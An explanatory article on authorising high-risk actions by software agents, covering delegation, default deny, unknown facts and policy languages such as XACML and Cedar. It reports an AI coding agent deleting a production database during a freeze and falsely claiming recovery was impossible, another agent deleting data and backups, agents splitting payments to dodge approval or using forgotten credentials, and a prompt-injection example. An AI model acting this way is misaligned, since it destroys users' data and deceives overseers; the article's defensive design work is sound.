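# Default denial and required approval for high-risk actions by software agents whose identity, delegation chain or expiry is unknown

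## The parts of an authorisation decision for a software agent

In computer security, authorisation means deciding whether a requested action may go ahead. For decades the requests came from people, or from programs whose steps a developer had written in advance. A software agent, as the term is now used, takes a goal from someone and works out the steps itself, usually with a large language model, which generates text and can also generate commands for other programs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals.

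An agent's action is high-risk if doing it wrongly would cause serious harm or be hard to undo, as with paying an invoice or deleting a database. Before a system allows such an action, it needs to establish whom the agent acts for, who vouches for its credential, how the agent got its authority and whether that authority still holds. If one of these facts is unknown, the system can refuse the request or hold it until a person confirms it, depending on which fact is missing and how much harm a mistake would do.

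### One payment, from instruction to bank

Dana, a finance manager, tells a payments agent to pay the week's invoices. She is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and whose authority it uses. Her company's identity service records her permission and signs a credential, a digital document that the agent can present to other systems as evidence of that permission. The identity service is the issuer, the party that signs or vouches for a credential.

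The grant is the permission itself. Dana's grant covers payments of up to €10,000 each to suppliers on the company's approved list, and it expires at 18:00 the same day. The company adds two rules. Payments above €5,000 need Dana's approval, and no payment may go to an account whose details changed in the last seven days. The second rule guards against a common fraud in which someone posing as a supplier sends "new bank details" shortly before an invoice is due.

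The payments agent reads the invoices, matches them to purchase orders and picks one for €3,200. It passes the job to a second agent that handles bank transfers, with a smaller grant that covers only this supplier and this amount and expires at 16:00. Dana has granted authority to the payments agent, which has granted part of it to the second agent, and this sequence of grants is the delegation chain. Each grant may narrow the authority but must never widen it, a rule called attenuation. The payments agent can give the second agent a lower spending limit or an earlier expiry than its own, but not the right to pay €20,000 or to carry on until midnight, because it never had those rights.

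Dana may also withdraw the grant before it expires, for example if she spots a forged invoice in the batch at 15:30. This is called revocation. The credential contains its expiry time, so any system that receives the credential can read it. Revocation happens after the credential is issued and does not change it, so a system can detect revocation only by checking a current record or receiving a notice.

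Finally, the second agent sends its request to the bank's interface, which programs use to submit transfers. Every transfer must first pass through a payment gateway that Dana's company runs in front of that interface. The bank does not have the company's supplier list or approval rules, so the gateway is where the company can apply them.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

The gateway establishes who is asking (authentication) by checking the issuer's signature on the credential and checking that the sender is the second agent. It must separately establish what that agent may do (authorisation), because an authenticated agent can still request a payment that nobody permitted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, makes the same distinction and adds rules on information flow, which govern where data may go after an agent has read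 it. For instance, a supplier's bank details might be appropriate in a payment order but not in an email.

NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes people sharing their passwords with agents, which undermines authentication. If Dana had done that, the bank would see Dana logging in, and nobody could later show whether she or the software had ordered a transfer. Fixed access keys have a related problem, because any person or program that obtains one can use it. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system operating it.

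Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, by which a user delegates part of their authority under stated conditions, from an approval, by which a user or reviewer explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or extends the grant. They also distinguish both from the availability of a tool. Although the second agent has a working "send transfer" function, Dana's grant and the company's rules determine whether it may use the function for this invoice.

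The University of Texas at Austin lecture *Authorization you build* divides the check on a request into four parts: whether the software can interpret the fields, whether the things named in them exist, whether this actor may request this effect, and whether a human accepted this exact effect. For the invoice, the gateway would check for a complete payment order, a real supplier and account, and a grant that covers the payment. Above €5,000, it would also check that Dana confirmed that exact payment. A well-formed request that names a real supplier can still fail because the grant doesn't cover it.

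Inside the gateway, a decision point evaluates the rules and returns an answer, and an enforcement point carries out that answer by letting the payment through or stopping it. Companies often separate the two so that one set of rules can serve many systems, and NIST's August post mentions AuthZEN, a specification that gives them a standard way to communicate. One risk of the separation is that a correct decision has no effect on any route that bypasses the enforcement point. If someone has left a direct bank login in a configuration file that the second agent can read, the agent may still be able to send the money after the gateway refuses the transfer. Security engineers call the requirement to check every protected operation "complete mediation".

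The decision point can allow a request, deny it, or hold it for approval. The table applies the example's rules to several requests. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the supplier is on the approved list, its account details are more than seven days old, and the grant is in force.

| Request | Answer | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| €3,200 at 15:10 | Allow | The grant covers it and no other rule applies |
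| €7,500 at 15:10 | Hold for approval | The amount is above €5,000 |
| €12,000 at 15:10 | Deny | The grant stops at €10,000 |
| €3,200 at 15:10, to an account changed three days ago | Deny | The seven-day rule forbids it |
| €3,200 at 18:05 | Deny | The grant has expired |

The gateway refuses a payment of €12,000 because no rule permits it, even though no rule specifically forbids it. This is called default deny, or implicit deny, and it applies an old design principle, fail-safe defaults. The gateway refuses the payment to the recently changed account because of an explicit deny, a written rule that overrides any rule permitting the request, in this case Dana's grant. The gateway holds the €7,500 payment and sends nothing to the bank until Dana confirms.

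### Why agents strain the scheme

None of this is new, and it works tolerably well for ordinary software. A developer fixes in code which component calls which, so a reviewer can read the list of calls and give each component the permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent assembles its sequence of calls while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. Dana stated a goal but did not specify whether the agent should take account numbers from the company's ledger or from the invoice, or whether it may send scanned invoices to an outside service that reads them. Each option involves different data and has different effects, and permission for one does not cover the others.

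In the example, suppose an approved supplier sends an invoice for €8,000. A single transfer would need Dana's approval, but two transfers of €4,000 would not. The agent may split the payment without meaning to evade approval, simply as the next thing it tries after a hold. A gateway that checks each request separately will not detect this, because each transfer is allowed on its own. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a session's history and budgets and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that requests are checked one at a time. If two transfers were checked simultaneously, both could be approved before either was counted against the budget.

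Text that the agent reads poses a different problem. An invoice might contain the line "Dana has already approved our new account". The agent can reasonably investigate this claim, but the line cannot authorise anything, because the supplier has no authority over Dana's money. Zhou and Zhang insist on this distinction between information that influences a decision and a source entitled to permit an action. Attackers exploit confusion between the two through prompt injection, planting instructions in material that an agent will process.

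Delegating work to a second agent makes the problem worse, because that agent may continue after the payments agent has changed its plan. It may still have a transfer queued when Dana withdraws the grant, or it may lose the bank's acknowledgement of a transfer and send it again, paying the supplier twice. A check made when the work began would have passed in each case, and Zhou and Zhang conclude that access control must track active delegates and pending operations for as long as the work runs.

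NIST warned in its August post that agents work at a pace and scale far beyond people's, may try several unpredictable routes to a goal and, given broad access, can delete entire datasets or codebases. It added that even a tightly limited agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. If Dana read the payment log at the end of the day, the transfers would already have gone. Asking her to approve every step would not solve this either, because people who face constant requests start to approve them without reading.

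### A rule in a prompt is not enforced

Suppose the company had put its €5,000 rule only in the payments agent's prompt, the text that instructs the model: "Ask Dana before paying more than €5,000." The agent would probably ask most of the time. But if it did not, a transfer of €7,500 would go straight to the bank, because the gateway would contain no such rule. An instruction in a prompt changes how likely an action is but leaves it possible, because the same model reads the instruction and generates the request.

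The best-known example dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the production system was supposed to change. The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) also reports that he told it not to change any code without permission.

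Much of the story rests on Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible". The agent's later explanations deserve less weight, because a model's description of its own conduct is also generated text. It told Lemkin that it had panicked and that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back. At least the second claim was false, as Lemkin then recovered the data himself.

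According to the UT Austin lecture, the freeze was only a verbal instruction, and the agent's credentials still worked. In the lecture's reconstruction, one credential gave access to both the development and production databases, no human saw the exact change before it ran, and no check in code could have rejected it. If someone had withdrawn the agent's write access to production at the start of the freeze, the command would have failed whatever text the model generated. Masad's remedies partly addressed this problem. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback tools and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without exposing live code.

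An agent can cause a similar loss without disobeying an instruction. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident in May 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation. Lemkin, by contrast, had stated a restriction, but no component enforced it.

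Even after rules move out of the prompt and into a decision point, someone still has to translate the intention into a condition that software can test. Zhou and Zhang note that such checks are only as good as the translation and the facts available to the software. The gateway can test whether a supplier is on the list, but it will let through a second payment of the same €3,200 invoice unless someone has written a rule about duplicates.

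### Where official guidance stands

NIST published its concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. It proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents, and much of it is questions. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to confine an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. They also ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that human approvals are meaningful.

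The listed standards correspond fairly well to the parts of Dana's payment. OAuth, a widely used framework for delegating access, could carry her grant to the payments agent. SPIFFE, a scheme for giving running programs cryptographic identities, could identify the two agents to the gateway. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, could create the agents' identities and revoke them. Next Generation Access Control could express the company's rules. The initial scope covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, for which the missing facts are likely to be hardest to supply.

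Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, later counted around 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Most respondents preferred to extend current standards rather than replace them, and NIST decided to cover consumer uses as well. On 15 September, NIST (2026) issued its final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which the concept paper had listed among the guidance the project would apply.

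Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Clancy (2026) set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter.

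Those tenets rule out the arrangement that failed Lemkin, and NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The tenets also work in combination. Biometric Update lists four measures to stop a confused-deputy attack, in which someone without authority gets an authorised program to act for them: delegation, least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions, which return the same answer for the same inputs.

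NIST concedes that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with worked implementations. David Soto, chief information security officer at the security firm Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting".

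## What it means for a fact to be unknown

The gateway in front of Dana's bank could sort payments into allow, hold and deny because it had every fact required to apply the company's rules. Often it will lack some of those facts. The seven-day rule, for example, depends on the date an account was last changed. Suppose the company keeps that date in a supplier register, which is a separate system. The gateway can lack the date in four ways.

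- Absent: the second agent's payment order has a field for the date, and the field is empty.
- Unverifiable: the order gives a date but no signature from the register, so the gateway cannot tell whether the agent took it from the register or from the supplier's own invoice.
- Unreachable: the gateway queries the register and gets no response.
- Out of date: the gateway has yesterday's copy of the register, and someone may have edited the account since.

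How to fill the gap depends on its cause. An agent can fill in an empty field and resend the order, and an outage may end within minutes. An unverifiable date needs evidence from the register, because a second statement from the same agent would add nothing. An old copy that shows a change three days ago is enough to forbid the payment under the rule, since any later edit would only make the last change more recent. But if the copy shows no change for a year, the account may still have changed after the copy was made.

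*Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) lists more reasons why a request may lack a fact. The network may lose it, or the certificate that contains it may have expired. A user may keep it private, not realise that the system needs it, or hide it because it is unfavourable. The fact may also not exist. For example, a supplier that has never changed its bank details has no change date, so an empty field is correct. The gateway receives the same empty field when the agent leaves out a date that does exist.

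### Missing facts and missing rules

*Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) shows how much an access decision can depend on a fact missing from the request. Its example is a university with three rules: faculty may assign grades, students may not assign grades, and anyone who is not faculty may enrol in courses. A student asks to enrol, but the request omits whether the student is also a member of faculty.

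Under one reading of the rules, everything the request omits is false, so the student is not faculty and may enrol. Under a stricter reading, the enrolment rule applies only if the request explicitly states that the student is not faculty. It does not, so no rule applies and the system uses its default. Under a third reading, the rules are interpreted together. Anyone who was both student and faculty would be both permitted and forbidden to assign grades. That is a contradiction, so the student cannot be faculty and may enrol. The same rules and request can therefore give different answers depending on how the language treats missing information.

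Treating omitted facts as false is convenient, because otherwise a request might have to list many things that are not true. But Tschantz and Krishnamurthi point out that "faculty" may be missing only because the system never checked. The payment gateway would make the same mistake if it read an empty date field as "no recent change".

Their stricter reading also conflates two situations that a gateway should distinguish. Suppose the second agent asks the gateway to close the company's bank account. None of Dana's grants or the company's rules mentions closing accounts, so the gateway already has the facts it needs to refuse by default. When the change date is missing, however, a rule covers the payment and may forbid it, but the gateway cannot evaluate the rule.

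*PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011) is a policy language for systems that decide by a requester's attributes, such as role or employer. It uses one symbol when a policy is irrelevant to the request and another when the request lacks the information needed to test whether the policy is relevant. An engine that recorded both as "not applicable" would ignore a prohibition that might apply.

### True, false and unknown

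A program that has only the values true and false must use one of them even when a date is missing. Three-valued logic adds the value unknown and extends AND and OR to cover it.

| AND | true | false | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |
| unknown | unknown | false | unknown |

| OR | true | false | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
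| false | true | false | unknown |
| unknown | true | unknown | unknown |

An AND is false if one side is false, and an OR is true if one side is true, even if the other side is unknown. Any other combination that includes an unknown is unknown. The negation of an unknown is also unknown. If the gateway cannot determine whether an account changed this week, it also cannot determine whether the account stayed the same.

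The company's conditions for sending a payment straight to the bank fit on one line:

*the grant covers the payment* AND *the account has not changed for seven days* AND (*the amount is at most €5,000* OR *Dana has approved it*)

The register is down at 15:10, when the gateway receives the request for the €3,200 payment. The grant covers the payment and the amount is small enough, so the first and last conditions are true, but the middle one is unknown. True AND unknown is unknown, so the gateway has no basis for allowing the payment.

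The same outage does not affect the decision on a €12,000 payment. The grant covers payments only up to €10,000, so the first condition is false, and false AND unknown is false. The gateway can refuse without waiting for the register. A payment can also go ahead despite an unknown. If the register is working but the record of Dana's approvals is unreachable, the €3,200 payment still passes, because "at most €5,000" is true, and true OR unknown is true.

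Logicians call these the strong tables. Griesmayer and Morisset also give a weak version, in which one unknown anywhere makes the whole result unknown. A gateway that used the weak AND could not decide on the €12,000 payment until the register came back, even though no date could have made the payment permissible.

Even the strong tables sometimes give "unknown" when the answer can be worked out. Suppose one team in Dana's company has written a rule permitting payments to domestic suppliers, and another team has written one permitting payments to foreign suppliers. If the gateway does not know where a supplier is based, each rule's condition is unknown, and unknown OR unknown is unknown. But every supplier is either domestic or foreign, so one of the two rules must permit the payment. The table still gives "unknown" because it combines the two results without taking into account that both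 depend on the same missing fact.

### Trying every possible value

A more thorough method is to fill in each unknown with every value it could have, evaluate the whole policy each time, and allow the request only if every result is "allow". For the supplier of unknown location, both evaluations allow the payment, so the gateway can send it.

If both the approved-supplier list and the register are unreachable when the €3,200 payment arrives, two yes/no facts are unknown, which gives four possible cases.

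| Supplier on the approved list? | Account changed in the last seven days? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Allow |
| Yes | Yes | Deny |
| No | No | Deny |
| No | Yes | Deny |

Only one case allows the payment, so the gateway must not send it yet. If the list becomes available and the supplier is on it, the first two rows remain. One allows the payment and the other denies it, so the gateway also needs the register. If the supplier is not on the list, both remaining rows deny the payment, and the gateway can refuse it without the register.

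The method satisfies what Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call safety: a system may grant an incomplete request only if it would also grant the complete one. They state it formally by ranking refusals below grants. Let *q* be a request and *q′* a request that contains everything in *q* and possibly more. A policy language is safe if, for every policy,

decision(*q*) ≤ decision(*q′*).

If the decision on *q* is "allow", the decision on *q′* must be "allow" too. If the decision on *q* is "deny", the decision on *q′* can be either, so more information may turn a refusal into a permission but never the reverse. The condition restricts only when requests can be granted, so a gateway that refused everything would satisfy it. A useful system must do more than meet this minimum requirement.

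Tschantz and Krishnamurthi justify the asymmetry on the grounds that published data is hard to retract. A bank transfer to a fraudster's account is about as hard to reverse. They add that requests in a safe language need only be accurate, whereas requests in an unsafe one must also be complete. The need for accuracy still matters when a fact can't be verified. If the gateway accepts an unsigned date as known, it has nothing to fill in, and the method will approve a payment based on a date the fraudster supplied. The gateway therefore has to treat an unverifiable value as unknown before the evaluation starts.

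Each additional yes/no unknown doubles the number of cases to try, so ten unknowns give 1,024. A gateway can usually avoid trying them all. A date has countless possible values, but the seven-day rule divides them into only two groups. The gateway can also leave out combinations that cannot occur, such as the university's student who is also faculty, if someone has good grounds for ruling them out. To reduce the work further, Tschantz and Krishnamurthi describe a system that starts with the information at hand and uses the policy to determine what to fetch next. With this approach, the gateway would never query the register about a €12,000 payment.

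### PTaCL and the requester who hides a fact

Crampton and Morisset built a version of this reasoning into PTaCL. They observed that earlier languages treated a failed check as an accidental hardware, software or network failure, and made a best effort to reach a decision anyway. In an open system, a requester may cause the failure by omitting information. PTaCL therefore returns a set of possible decisions.

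Each rule has a target, which tests whether the rule applies to a request. If the target matches, the result is the rule's decision; otherwise it is "not applicable". If the request lacks the attribute that the target tests, PTaCL keeps both possibilities. With no change date, the seven-day rule gives {deny, not applicable}, and Dana's grant gives {allow}. PTaCL combines every member of one set with every member of the other, and a deny outweighs an allow, so the result is {deny, allow}. The PTaCL paper recommends a cautious last step, in which the system allows a request only if the set is exactly {allow}. Under that step, the payment does not go through.

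This takes less computation than evaluating the whole policy many times, but the sets can include combinations that could never occur. For example, the two rules on domestic and foreign suppliers would each contribute "not applicable" as a possibility, so PTaCL would have to evaluate the impossible case in which neither applied.

A requester can escape a deny rule by withholding a fact, which Crampton and Morisset call an attribute-hiding attack. In their example, company A lets its workers read confidential files unless they also work for its competitor, B. Each request lists the user's employers. The system should refuse someone who works for both companies, but if she leaves B off the list, it lets her read the files.

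PTaCL's sets do not detect this omission. If she had removed both employers, the request would contain no employer attribute, and PTaCL would detect the gap. Because A is still there, the attribute is present but does not include B, so the test for B returns a definite "no match". Trying every possible value has the same weakness, because it can fill in only the facts that the system has identified as missing.

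Dana's gateway would be open to the attack if it let the second agent supply the account's history as a list of dates. An agent misled by a forged invoice, or a person who had taken control of the agent, could delete the entry from three days ago and leave last year's, and the list would still look complete.

One of Crampton and Morisset's two defences assumes that whichever service supplies an attribute returns all its values or none, so a partial list can never reach the decision point. A gateway that reads the history directly from the register comes close to meeting this assumption, but they concede that it may fail where an organisation has little control over the services.

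The other defence restricts how people write policies. Removing information from a request must never make a target match, which rules out most uses of "not", and the policy may combine its parts only with PTaCL's AND and its deny-by-default operator. Under these restrictions, Crampton and Morisset prove that if the system allows a partial request, it would also allow the full one. The proof depends on the cautious last step and on an unusual feature of PTaCL's AND, where "not applicable" outweighs "allow", so a requester gains nothing by making a deny rule stop applying. The same feature means that a deny rule that correctly does not apply can block a legitimate request.

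Griesmayer and Morisset turned the idea into a test for individual policies. They call a policy resistant if, whenever it allows a request, it also allows every request that adds information to that request. Their example is an organisation sponsored by Austria and France, in which nobody may review a document submitted by a compatriot. For a document from an Austrian, one version of the policy denies Austrians and allows everyone else. A reviewer with both nationalities can gain access by hiding the Austrian one, so this version is not resistant. A second version allows French citizens and denies everyone else. Nobody can gain access under it by hiding a nationality, so it is resistant.

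But the second version lets the French-Austrian reviewer in even when she declares both nationalities. It defeats the attack partly by dropping the restriction on dual nationals, which was the purpose of the rule. Resistance shows only that nobody gains by hiding information, so someone still has to check that the policy decides honest requests correctly.

The ATRAP tool searches for pairs of requests that violate resistance and can also attempt a machine-checked proof that no such pairs exist. Its counterexamples and proofs are sound, but for some policies it finds neither.

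Dana's rule would be safer if it required positive evidence, so that the company allows the payment only if the register confirms that the account has not changed for seven days. If an agent then withholds the confirmation, its own payment does not go through.

### Indeterminate results in XACML

OASIS, an industry standards body, maintains XACML, a widely used standard for writing such policies. The ratified text is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017). OASIS's draft successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (18 February 2026), keeps the XACML 3.0 model but does not depend on the XML data format.

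Both have an answer for rules that the engine could not evaluate, Indeterminate. According to Crampton and Williams (2017), in *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control*, version 2.0 used it only to signal an error, and version 3.0 added which decisions the engine might have reached without the error. The ACAL draft defines three variants:

| Result | What the rule or policy could have returned | Example at the gateway |
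|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate{P} | Permit, but not deny | A second grant from Dana, which the gateway cannot read |
| Indeterminate{D} | Deny, but not permit | The seven-day rule without a date |
| Indeterminate{DP} | Either | A file with rules of both kinds, which the gateway cannot load |

The engine uses the letters to determine whether the error could change the outcome. If Dana's main grant permits a payment and a second grant returns Indeterminate{P}, the engine can still permit the payment, because the missing fact could only have added another reason to allow it. But if the seven-day rule returns Indeterminate{D}, the engine can no longer safely permit the payment, because the missing date might have led to a refusal.

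The reasoning goes back to an October 2008 discussion on the mailing list of the XACML committee at OASIS. Erik Rissanen, a committee member, proposed replacing each Indeterminate with permit, deny and not applicable in turn. If the overall result changed, the engine should pass the Indeterminate up to the enforcement point. He objected to a rule in version 2.0 that turned some errors into "deny". He argued that hiding errors leaves faulty policies unnoticed, and that an attacker could exploit the rule by interrupting the services that supply attributes. Rissanen credited the idea of recording the possible results to a colleague, Olav Bandmann, and thought it too complicated to propose, but version 3.0 adopted it.

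The protection is limited, partly because the letters stay inside the decision point and the enforcement point receives only a plain Indeterminate. Griesmayer and Morisset also note that XACML lets whoever builds the system decide whether to treat that result as a refusal or as permission. If the gateway lets every Indeterminate payment through, cautious evaluation does little to protect the system.

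The other feature is a default setting. In the ACAL draft, a missing attribute produces an empty collection and no error unless the policy author has marked the attribute as one that must be present. A seven-day rule that searches the empty collection for any change in the last week finds none, so its condition is false and the engine records the rule as not applicable. The payment goes ahead without an Indeterminate. If the author had written the rule to take the latest date in the collection, with no fallback value, the empty collection would have caused an Indeterminate. The two wordings look equivalent but give different results when the attribute is missing, and marking it as mandatory removes the difference.

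With the mark in place, the decision point can also tell the enforcement point which attributes it lacked. The gateway can then fetch them and resubmit the request. The draft forbids the decision point from listing an attribute as missing if the request already supplied it, so the exchange has to end.

### How a forbidden request gets through under default deny

Under default deny, a system refuses any action it cannot justify. A missing fact leads to refusal only if it belongs to a rule that permits. Cedar, an open-source policy language also used in the cloud service Amazon Verified Permissions, shows what happens when the fact belongs to a rule that forbids.

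A Cedar policy is either a permit rule or a forbid rule. For each request, the engine evaluates every rule to true, false or error. The engine allows the request if at least one permit rule is true and no forbid rule is true. A rule that produces an error has no effect on the decision. As of January 2026, Cedar's documentation still lists this property as "skip on error".

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), an engineering blog post, gives an example with two rules. The first permits connections to any endpoint (an address at which a service accepts connections). The second forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless a field called viaAdminNetwork is true. The application that builds the requests sets this field to true for calls from the administrators' network. For all other calls it omits the field, though the rule's writer expected it to be false.

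| viaAdminNetwork | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Allow |
| false | Satisfied | Satisfied | Deny |
| missing | Satisfied | Error, skipped | Allow |

The last row shows the failure. Reading a missing field causes an error, so Cedar skips the forbid rule and the permit rule allows the request. Default deny doesn't apply, because a permit rule is satisfied. Worse, the field is missing from precisely those calls that the forbid rule was meant to stop. This violates the safety condition, since Cedar allows the incomplete request and would deny the complete one.

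The seven-day rule fails in the same way if the company writes it like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.daysSinceChange < 7 };
```

When the register is down and the gateway sends no value for daysSinceChange, the rule drops out and Dana's grant permits the payment.

Cedar's designers considered denying every request for which any policy produced an error. According to Cedar's documentation, they decided against it because an application might run well on 100 policies and then start refusing everything when a 101st with a mistake was added. Cedar avoids that sudden failure by skipping policies that produce errors. It also reports which policies failed, and why, alongside its decision, so the application can choose whether to deny the request.

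The argument is strongest when the mistake is in the policy itself, such as a misspelt field name, which could affect every user until someone fixed it. It is weaker when one request lacks one fact, because refusing that payment doesn't affect the others. Skipping a forbid rule that produces an error also weakens a benefit described in the documentation, that a reader can rely on each forbid rule to override any permit rule. This is true only for requests on which the forbid rule runs without an error.

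An error in a permit rule has the opposite effect and removes access. One Cloud Please describes a login rule that should admit anyone at the primary site, and a special emergency account from anywhere, but the field name for the emergency account has a typo. Cedar evaluates an OR from left to right and stops at the first true condition, so ordinary logins never reach the typo. In an emergency, the first condition is false, the second causes an error, and the account cannot log in. The order of the conditions matters in Cedar, unlike in the three-valued table, because true OR error is true but error OR true is an error.

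One Cloud Please suggests several remedies for the missing field. The application can always send a value. The rule can use Cedar's "has" operator to test that the field exists before reading it. The rule's author can also check it against a schema, which describes the fields that requests may contain. According to Cedar's security guidance, the validator detects rules that read an optional field without first testing for it. Policies that pass validation do not cause such errors at run time, provided that requests also conform to the schema. This protection is lost if the schema lists the field as mandatory but the application omits it.

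The test for existence needs care. The guidance illustrates it with a condition of the form "the field exists and its value is below 100". That is right for a permit rule. Transferred to the seven-day rule, it gives:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context has daysSinceChange && context.daysSinceChange < 7 };
```

Now a missing field makes the condition false. The forbid rule does not apply, and the payment goes through as before, except that Cedar no longer reports an error that might have alerted somebody. The rule has to forbid the payment unless the evidence is there:

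```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { context has daysSinceChange && context.daysSinceChange >= 7 };
```

A supplier that has never changed its details then also needs a value, such as the number of days since the company first recorded the account.

As a backstop, the application can override an "allow" when Cedar reports an error, but doing so for every error brings back the problem of the 101st policy. Because Cedar names the rules that failed, the gateway can instead follow the logic of Indeterminate{P}, letting the decision stand when only permit rules failed and refusing when a forbid rule failed. For an irreversible payment, refusing on any error may still be worth the occasional stoppage.

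All of these remedies detect only missing fields. A date copied from a forged invoice, or read from yesterday's copy of the register, arrives in the right field with the right type, and Cedar compares it with seven as if it were reliable. The gateway has to handle such values before it calls the engine. It can remove a date whose signature it cannot verify, so that the existence test finds the date missing, and send the time at which it last read the register, so that a rule can reject a copy more than a few minutes old.

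## Why refuse by default, and what refusal costs

A gateway that refuses whenever it lacks a fact will turn away some payments that Dana did authorise. The case for accepting these refusals goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. One is fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. It is the principle behind default deny, where a system refuses any access that it has not been told to permit. The alternative is to start from full access and list what to refuse.

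### The argument for default deny

People can list what an agent should do more reliably than everything it must not do. Dana's company can write down that the payments agent pays approved suppliers, up to a limit, until 18:00. A list of prohibitions would have to include setting up standing orders, raising its own limit, closing the account, and whatever functions the bank adds to its interface next year. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that in a large system some objects will get too little thought. Default deny stops an agent from using a function that nobody considered, while default allow permits it.

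Agents weaken this premise somewhat. Nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, so a list of permissions will have gaps too. An agent that researches suppliers on the web may need to visit hundreds of sites that nobody could name in advance. Payments and deletions are easier to list, because a finance agent needs only a few such functions.

Gaps in a list of permissions also tend to get noticed. If the company forgets to add a new supplier to its approved list, the gateway refuses the payment, the supplier complains and someone corrects the list. But if the company forgets to write the seven-day rule, every genuine payment still goes through, along with the payment to a fraudster, and the company may find out only when the real supplier asks why its invoice is overdue. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a mistake in a rule that excludes access "may go unnoticed in normal use".

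A wrongful refusal gets corrected only if somebody wants the action and sees that it was refused. If a payments agent skips a refused invoice and reports the batch as finished, the mistake could go unnoticed for weeks.

The remaining premise is that a wrongful refusal does less harm than a wrongful permission. If the gateway wrongly refuses to pay a supplier, the supplier may get its money a day late, whereas the company may never recover money sent to a fraudster. The difference in harm varies between actions, so refusal has to be justified for each kind of action. Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles serve best as warnings and are not absolute rules.

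### How sure the gateway has to be

Let *p* be the probability that a request is unauthorised, *B* the benefit of allowing it if it is authorised, and *L* the loss from allowing it if it is not. Refusing counts as zero. On average, allowing the request is worth

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*,

which is above zero only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose paying an €8,000 invoice today rather than tomorrow is worth €50 to the company in staff time and goodwill. If the request is unauthorised, the company loses the €8,000. The gateway should therefore send the payment without further checks only if fewer than one in 161 such requests (50/8,050, or about 0.6 per cent) is unauthorised.

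With a threshold this low, refusing can be the right policy even when most of the refused actions are legitimate. Suppose one in 50 payments to recently changed accounts is fraudulent, each payment is for €8,000, and the company gains €50 from each genuine one. If it allowed 50 of them, it would gain 49 × €50, or €2,450, and lose €8,000, so it does better to refuse all 50.

The threshold moves with the stakes, as these invented figures show.

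| Action | *B* | *L* | Allow if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether an invoice has been paid | €1 | €0.10 | 91% |
| Read a supplier's bank details | €1 | €500 | 0.2% |
| Pay €8,000 a day early | €50 | €8,000 | 0.6% |
| Pay €8,000 to a supplier that will otherwise stop deliveries | €2,050 | €8,000 | 20% |

Reading an invoice's status does almost no harm, so the gateway can allow it even when the request is probably unauthorised. Reading bank details has a much higher threshold, although both actions only read data. In the last row, refusal would cost the company €2,000 in missed deliveries. *B* must include that sum because it measures the whole difference between paying and refusing.

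The formula can guide a company's thinking, but a gateway couldn't compute it, because nobody can estimate *p* to a tenth of a per cent for an agent they have never seen. The value of *p* also depends on the rule the company chooses. If the gateway allowed payments whenever the supplier register was down, fraudsters would learn to send theirs during outages, and *p* would rise at those times.

*L* is also hard to estimate. An agent can repeat a mistake a hundred times before anyone looks at the log, so the relevant loss may be the total for the whole run. Averages are a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the company, and some of the harm may fall on people outside it. The formula also considers only two choices, allowing the action or refusing it. If the gateway can fetch the missing fact or ask Dana, it may keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk.

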